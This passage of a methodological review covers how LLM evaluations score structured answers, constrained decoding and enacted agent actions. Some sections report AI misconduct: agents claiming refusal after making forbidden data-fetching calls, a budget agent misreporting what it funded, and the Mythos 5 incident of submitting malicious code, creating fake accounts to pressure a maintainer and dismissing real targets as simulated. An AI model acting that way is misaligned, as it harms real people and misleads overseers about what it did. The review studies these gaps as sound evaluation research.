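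Kurt replied to Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that builds tools for structured output. Kurt noted that one of the study's structured prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt also re-scored a file of stored free-text replies from the last-letter task. Accuracy was 35% with a strict answer-matching pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a broader set of patterns. Kurt wrote the broader patterns after seeing which replies the strict one missed, so they were bound to do well on that file.

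With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks when structure was enforced. On the last-letter task, it scored 77% with enforced structure and 73% without, a difference of six answers out of 150. This is good evidence against the large loss reported in the original study, but weak evidence of a gain.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, late 2024), an independent replication, confirmed Kurt's result for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task of tracking swapped objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free text and 90% with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 93% and 66%. The schema condition produced no parsing errors on this task, so unreadable replies cannot explain the gap.

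The 2026 studies separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, which software does by blocking any token that would break the format. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the six open models averaged 61.5% on three reasoning benchmarks in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came with the request. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt only requested a format.

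Even here, part of the apparent loss was a scoring artifact. On competition mathematics, the average loss was 10.1 points with a rule-based matcher but 6.6 with an LLM judge, about a third smaller. The judge accepted an answer that the rules had rejected in 3.3% of free-text replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that requiring JSON lowers accuracy more when a model is closer to its capacity limit. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it. Lee and colleagues found no such loss in Haiku, but Fan's JSON instructions were 1,774 characters long and required several fields of analysis. Fan attributes most of Haiku's drop to replies that hit the length limit.

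Fan also reports no parsing failures. But when the scorer could not read the JSON, it took the last number in the reply, and an unfinished solution nearly always contains a number. The scorer would therefore have counted truncated replies as wrong answers. A parser that accepts only a marked final line would have recorded them as invalid, which would have pointed to truncation as the cause.

Evidence on enforcement is mixed. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it does no harm under certain conditions. Suppose the model has already written its reasoning, and the correct answer $y^*$ is in the permitted format. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, given that the answer has been correct so far. Enforcement removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the rest, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

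$$P_{\text{enforced}}(y^*)=\frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(y^*),$$

because each $Z_t$ is at most 1. Some of this gain is only better compliance, since the proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong.

The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays fixed, but enforcing a format from the first token can change it. That may be why *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern from Lee and colleagues: requesting JSON changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the worrying outcome for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

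### A valid code that answers a different question

Enforcement has another drawback for studies of prompt wording, because it returns a permitted answer even when the model would otherwise have written something else. Guo and colleagues report a serious example. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The software compared only the probabilities of those five numbers at the start of the reply.

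In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on the letter A. The five numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion, but the software rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and returned a forecast as usual. When the model could write freely, it answered the quoted question with "A" and then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked a question the reader got right above one the reader got wrong with probability 0.493, about the same as a coin toss. When Guo and colleagues started each model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the probability rose to 0.615. The forecasts were still slightly less accurate, by squared error, than always predicting 50%.

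Deleting the instruction from the quoted question also stopped the Qwen3 models from starting their replies with a letter. Two prompts that request the same forecast could therefore produce very different scores because only one quotes that instruction. The same fault appears in OpenCompass, where 27 of 131 configurations for LLM judges quote a lettered question and then take the first A or B in the judge's reply as its verdict.

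Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted options' first tokens and treating a median below 0.5 as a warning. A score can still be useful when this total is low. In one confidence measure, "True" and "False" had tiny probabilities, yet comparing them still ranked the models' trivia answers well. So evaluators also need to look at what the model writes without restrictions, and to check that the options do not all begin with the same token.

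An evaluator who sees only the model's text cannot add up probabilities but can choose not to enforce the answer format. Not enforcing it is usually better anyway in a study of prompt effects, because a missing code may mean that the wording confused the model or made it refuse.

### Reasoning first, or the code alone?

Asking for the code alone can greatly reduce accuracy on tasks that take several steps. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini hard mathematics problems and forced it to submit each answer through a function call. The model wrote only the contents of the call, without reasoning first, and scored 10%, compared with 60% when it could work in free text. A function call is a more elaborate format than a three-character code, but asking for the code alone would also leave the model no room to reason.

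Letting the model reason before it formats the answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. In another of Fan's experiments, Haiku 4.5 scored 89% in free text, 54% when it reasoned inside JSON, and 82% when it reasoned in prose and then converted the result to JSON. Lee and colleagues split the work into two calls, one to answer freely and one to reformat. This was significantly more accurate than formatting in a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two.

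The second call also acts as a matcher, because a model reads the first answer and rewrites it. It therefore needs the same checks as any judge. Putting a final code line in the original reply avoids that step. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle course in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, after which software enforces the format.

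Asking the model to reason before it gives the code has two drawbacks. It makes replies longer, so the length limit has to be high enough for every prompt variant. It can also change the answer being studied, since the gambling and voting experiments suggest that a model may choose differently after reasoning than it does immediately. If a study is about immediate choices, asking for the code alone is appropriate, but a prompt effect found that way may not hold when the model reasons first.

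## When should a study measure what the model does instead of what it says?

An answer code shows which option a model picked, but an agent with tools may then do something else, or try to act and fail. An evaluator can instead score an enacted outcome, a result read from what the model did, such as a logged action, a changed file or the output of a program it wrote. Kozachek and Srivastava did this in *Read and Ignore* by sorting runs by the files each one left behind.

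Suppose an agent has $100,000 in a reserve account and must divide it among health, education and housing. It moves money with a transfer tool, which rejects any transfer larger than the remaining balance. An evaluator could score any of four things:

| What the evaluator scores | In the budget task |
|---|---|
| Stated intention | "Health gets half, and the other two share the rest." |
| Selected action code | Three tool calls: $50,000 to health, $40,000 to education, $20,000 to housing |
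| Executed action | Two transfers go through, and the tool rejects the third because only $10,000 is left |
| Consequence | Health has $50,000, education has $40,000, housing has nothing and $10,000 is unspent |

The agent then writes, "I have funded all three areas, with half the budget going to health." A judge reading that summary would record housing as funded. The evaluator instead uses the final ledger, which shows shares of 50%, 40% and 0%, with 10% unspent.

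To compare two wordings, let $a_{vk}$ be the share of the money in account $k$ at the end of a run under wording $v$. The share of the budget that ends up in a different place is

$$d=\frac12\sum_k|a_{1k}-a_{2k}|.$$

If the second wording leads to shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, with nothing unspent, then $d=\tfrac12(0+10+20+10)=20\%$, even though the agent could have written the same summary both times.

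The evaluator should keep the tool calls as well as the ledger. The rejected call shows that the agent tried to fund housing, which matters if the study is about the agent's choices. The empty housing account matters more to someone deciding whether to let the agent manage a budget.

### Different queries, same results

Running a program or query also avoids comparing its text with a reference. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had models turn plain-English requests into queries for Joern, a tool that searches the structure of source code. Qwen 2.5 72B attempted 20 tasks three times each. Its query matched the reference text exactly in 26.7% of attempts, but returned the same results as the reference in 43.3%. Exact matching therefore rejected 10 of the 26 attempts that returned the right results.

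Two queries can differ in their text and still do the same job. A query for the public methods of a class can select either the class or the public methods first. It can also reach the same methods by a different route through the code.

When Narasimhan compared results, a second system was 15 points better, and exact matching would also have exaggerated that lead. In the second system, the model filled in a JSON form and a fixed program turned the form into a query. That program always writes a given request in the same way, so exact matching rejects fewer of its correct queries.

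Comparing results can be too lenient, because a wrong query sometimes returns the right answer by chance. Suppose the task is to list the public methods that call `execute`, and the model's query leaves out the condition "public". If every method that calls `execute` in the test project is public, the list will still be correct. Tasks whose correct answer is an empty list are especially easy to pass this way, since many wrong queries return nothing.

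Narasimhan checked that every reference query returned results, but ran each task on only one project, so a few of the 26 successes may have been lucky. Testing on more projects would catch most such cases. If a wrong query has a 20% chance of matching on any one project, it has a 0.8% chance ($0.2^3$) of matching on all of three independent projects. Real projects share coding conventions, so the true figure would be higher.

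### A randomised study without a matcher or judge

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, studied a prompt effect directly by running the programs that models wrote. The study, SPECFORM, tested whether the format of a written theory affects how similarly GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turn it into a program. It used five short theories based on psychology, such as one about how people keep track of where a memory came from.

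One format presented each statement as a sentence, and the other put the same phrases on separate lines labelled "HOLD FIXED", "INTERVENE" and "REQUIRED DIRECTION". Panossian divided the experiment into 16 blocks, each with one slot per format, and used public random numbers to decide which slot got which format. Both models translated all five accounts in every slot, which gave $16\times2\times2\times5=320$ programs.

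Each program was a set of 11 equations in a restricted language. The same equation can be written in many ways, such as $2x+3x$ for $5x$, so comparing text would have exaggerated the differences between programs. Instead, an evaluation program ran numeric tests fixed in advance, changing one or two inputs at a time and recording how the 11 outputs changed. Panossian cites Hua and colleagues' finding about rigid answer extraction as a reason for using neither an answer matcher nor an LLM judge. All 320 replies were valid programs, so invalid replies could not have created a format effect.

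The tests measured similarity, not correctness, because the accounts had no single correct program. Let $d_{\text{prose}}$ and $d_{\text{labels}}$ be the distances between the two models' responses to the same account under each format. The first measure was

$$M=\frac{2(d_{\text{prose}}-d_{\text{labels}})}{d_{\text{prose}}+d_{\text{labels}}},$$

which is positive when the labels bring the programs closer together. The second measure was how often two programs for the same account were closer than two programs for different accounts, with 50% expected by chance. Panossian required both to improve, because a format could make the accounts easier to tell apart just by pushing all the programs further apart.

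Three controls tested the cause of any improvement in the second measure. The first left out whether each output rose or fell, the second allowed the responses to be matched in any order, and the third deliberately mismatched them 512 times. The labelled format's advantage had to exceed what these controls produced.

The hypothesis failed, meeting only 19 of 108 preregistered criteria. Programs for the same account were closer in only 47% to 52% of comparisons, depending on the test and the scale. In one result that did favour the labels, $M$ averaged 0.52 on the original scale when two inputs changed at once, meaning the distance was about 41% smaller. After Panossian converted the responses to ranks, $M$ was 0.07 (about 7% smaller), below the preregistered minimum of 0.15.

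This is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, because removing the matcher eliminated one source of error but did not make the tests sensitive. Panossian ran no positive control, a comparison with a known difference that the tests should detect. The tests could not even identify which programs came from the same account, although the accounts differ far more than the formats do. Between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses were exactly zero, depending on the output, model and type of test, so the tests may have missed much of what the programs did.

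### Do words and actions respond to prompts in the same way?

Few studies vary the prompt and record both words and actions. The poker study compared stated decisions with logged actions, but its prompt probably changed along with its parser. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) come closer in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models tools for fetching sensitive data, such as patient records, and asked for data the models should not have fetched. They recorded whether the model refused in its final message and, separately, whether it had made a forbidden tool call.

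The table gives the share of runs with no forbidden call for three of the models, under three system prompts.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

These prompts give different instructions, so a model should respond to them differently. A fairer test of wording compared requests that named the data to query with requests that only described the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2 (10 points, p = 0.018), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing six models.

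The final message often did not match the tool calls. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, about 35% of the total, but it had made a forbidden call in 211 of them, so only about 7% of all runs had a refusal and no forbidden call. Some of these 211 runs may not be contradictions, because the model could have fetched the data, seen what it was and then decided not to share it.

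In the same study, the measured effect of a safeguard depended on whether an evaluator scored the call or its consequence. In some runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from the tools' output. The software had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, but under the neutral prompt it reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

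A UK AISI investigation compared what a model said with what it did from the same starting point. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by real people and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation.

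According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether proceeding would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person did not reduce the attack rate. Because the model was asked about harm rather than what it would do next, its answer was not a statement of what it would choose to do.

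Other studies use "behaviour" more loosely. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told 12 models to adopt an agreeable personality. This greatly increased their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire, but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether they changed their answers to moral dilemmas to match a user's opinion. Both measures were written answers, and an agreeable person need not give way on a moral question. The result shows that a prompt can affect two kinds of answer differently, but it doesn't show how a prompt affects actions.

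Studies of "revealed preferences" raise the same problem. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the term for decisions in concrete written scenarios, as opposed to general principles. *Mind the Gap*, the study of 24 models' stated preferences, also inferred revealed preferences from written dilemmas and used a language model to sort the answers. In both studies, the models selected options but did not carry them out.

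The match between the two kinds of preference also depended on which answers the models could give. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the questions about principles. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or became negative for many of them.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' completed actions with their stated beliefs, but did not vary the prompt. The agents worked together in a simulated house, where each knew things the others didn't. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average.

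Those two figures use different standards. Averaged over single attempts, the seven models completed about 5% of the hard tasks, still far below 45%. On the standard tasks, however, they completed 18.7% and answered 19.1% of the belief questions correctly, and both Gemini models scored higher on task completion than on the belief questions. The generator of the hard tasks was given more examples of tasks that models had failed to complete, which would tend to lower task success more than belief scores.

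### Errors in action logs

Researchers still need rules to classify the actions in a log, and these rules can have different error rates for different prompts. Cartagena and Teixeira tested their rules on legitimate requests. The rules flagged a forbidden action in 1.8% of runs under the neutral prompt and 7.7% under the prompt that encouraged tool use. DeepSeek accounted for 92 of the 147 flagged runs, so the problem was smaller for most other models.

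Not all of these flags were clearly mistakes. In one case, DeepSeek was asked to check a single setting. It found the setting but then fetched the entire configuration, which the rule flagged as exposing secrets. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether "forbidden" refers to the model's purpose or to the data it fetched.

A model can also be scored as safe because it made no tool calls. DeepSeek seemed safer when encouraged to use tools, but the share of runs with no tool calls had risen from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share with no forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the prompt affected which runs contained a call.

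Defaults cause a similar problem in the budget task. Suppose the software gives any untouched budget entirely to health. If the agent normally gives half the budget to health, but a new wording leads it to make no transfers in 30% of runs, health's average share rises from 50% to $0.7\times50+0.3\times100=65\%$. The agent would seem to favour health more, although it had only become less likely to act. The evaluator should report runs with no transfers separately and vary the default.

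Software must also parse tool calls. Narasimhan excluded Llama 3.3 70B from tests of an agent system because 36 of its 60 runs failed. Some failures came from rate limits and others from tool calls in a format the parser rejected. A study should keep a separate count of malformed calls for each prompt wording, as it should for invalid answer codes.

Behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real use, especially if one wording makes a task look more like a test. In the UK AISI replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, where the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

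Recording a model's actions can't answer some questions, such as what it believes about inflation or how it would explain a decision. An action also doesn't show why the model took it. An agent that takes a wrong turn may have misjudged its position, wanted to go somewhere else or failed to act on what it knew. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities in a simple grid world by estimating the agent's beliefs and preferences as well as recording its moves.

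### When is an answer code enough?

An answer code is enough when the study is about the answer itself, as in an exam or an opinion survey, or when software acts directly on the code. If a program approves a loan whenever the model returns VQ7, then returning VQ7 is the decision, and the evaluator only needs to confirm that the program works.

Measuring what the model does is worthwhile when the study makes a claim about what an agent will do over several steps, when many different texts could produce a correct result, or when the model might misreport its actions. The runs can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on nearly 17,500 short runs with mock tools.

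Building a sound environment can be harder. When Juneja and colleagues removed a check that an agent with full information could complete each task, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. A prompt comparison on such tasks would show no effect because every run would fail.

If having the agent act on every item takes too many resources, the evaluator can collect codes for every item and have the agent act on only a random sample under each wording. PPI++, described earlier, can then combine the two, with the codes replacing the matcher's labels and the results of the agent's actions replacing the hand labels. The evaluator should do this separately for each wording, since one prompt may make the agent more likely than another to follow through on its choice.
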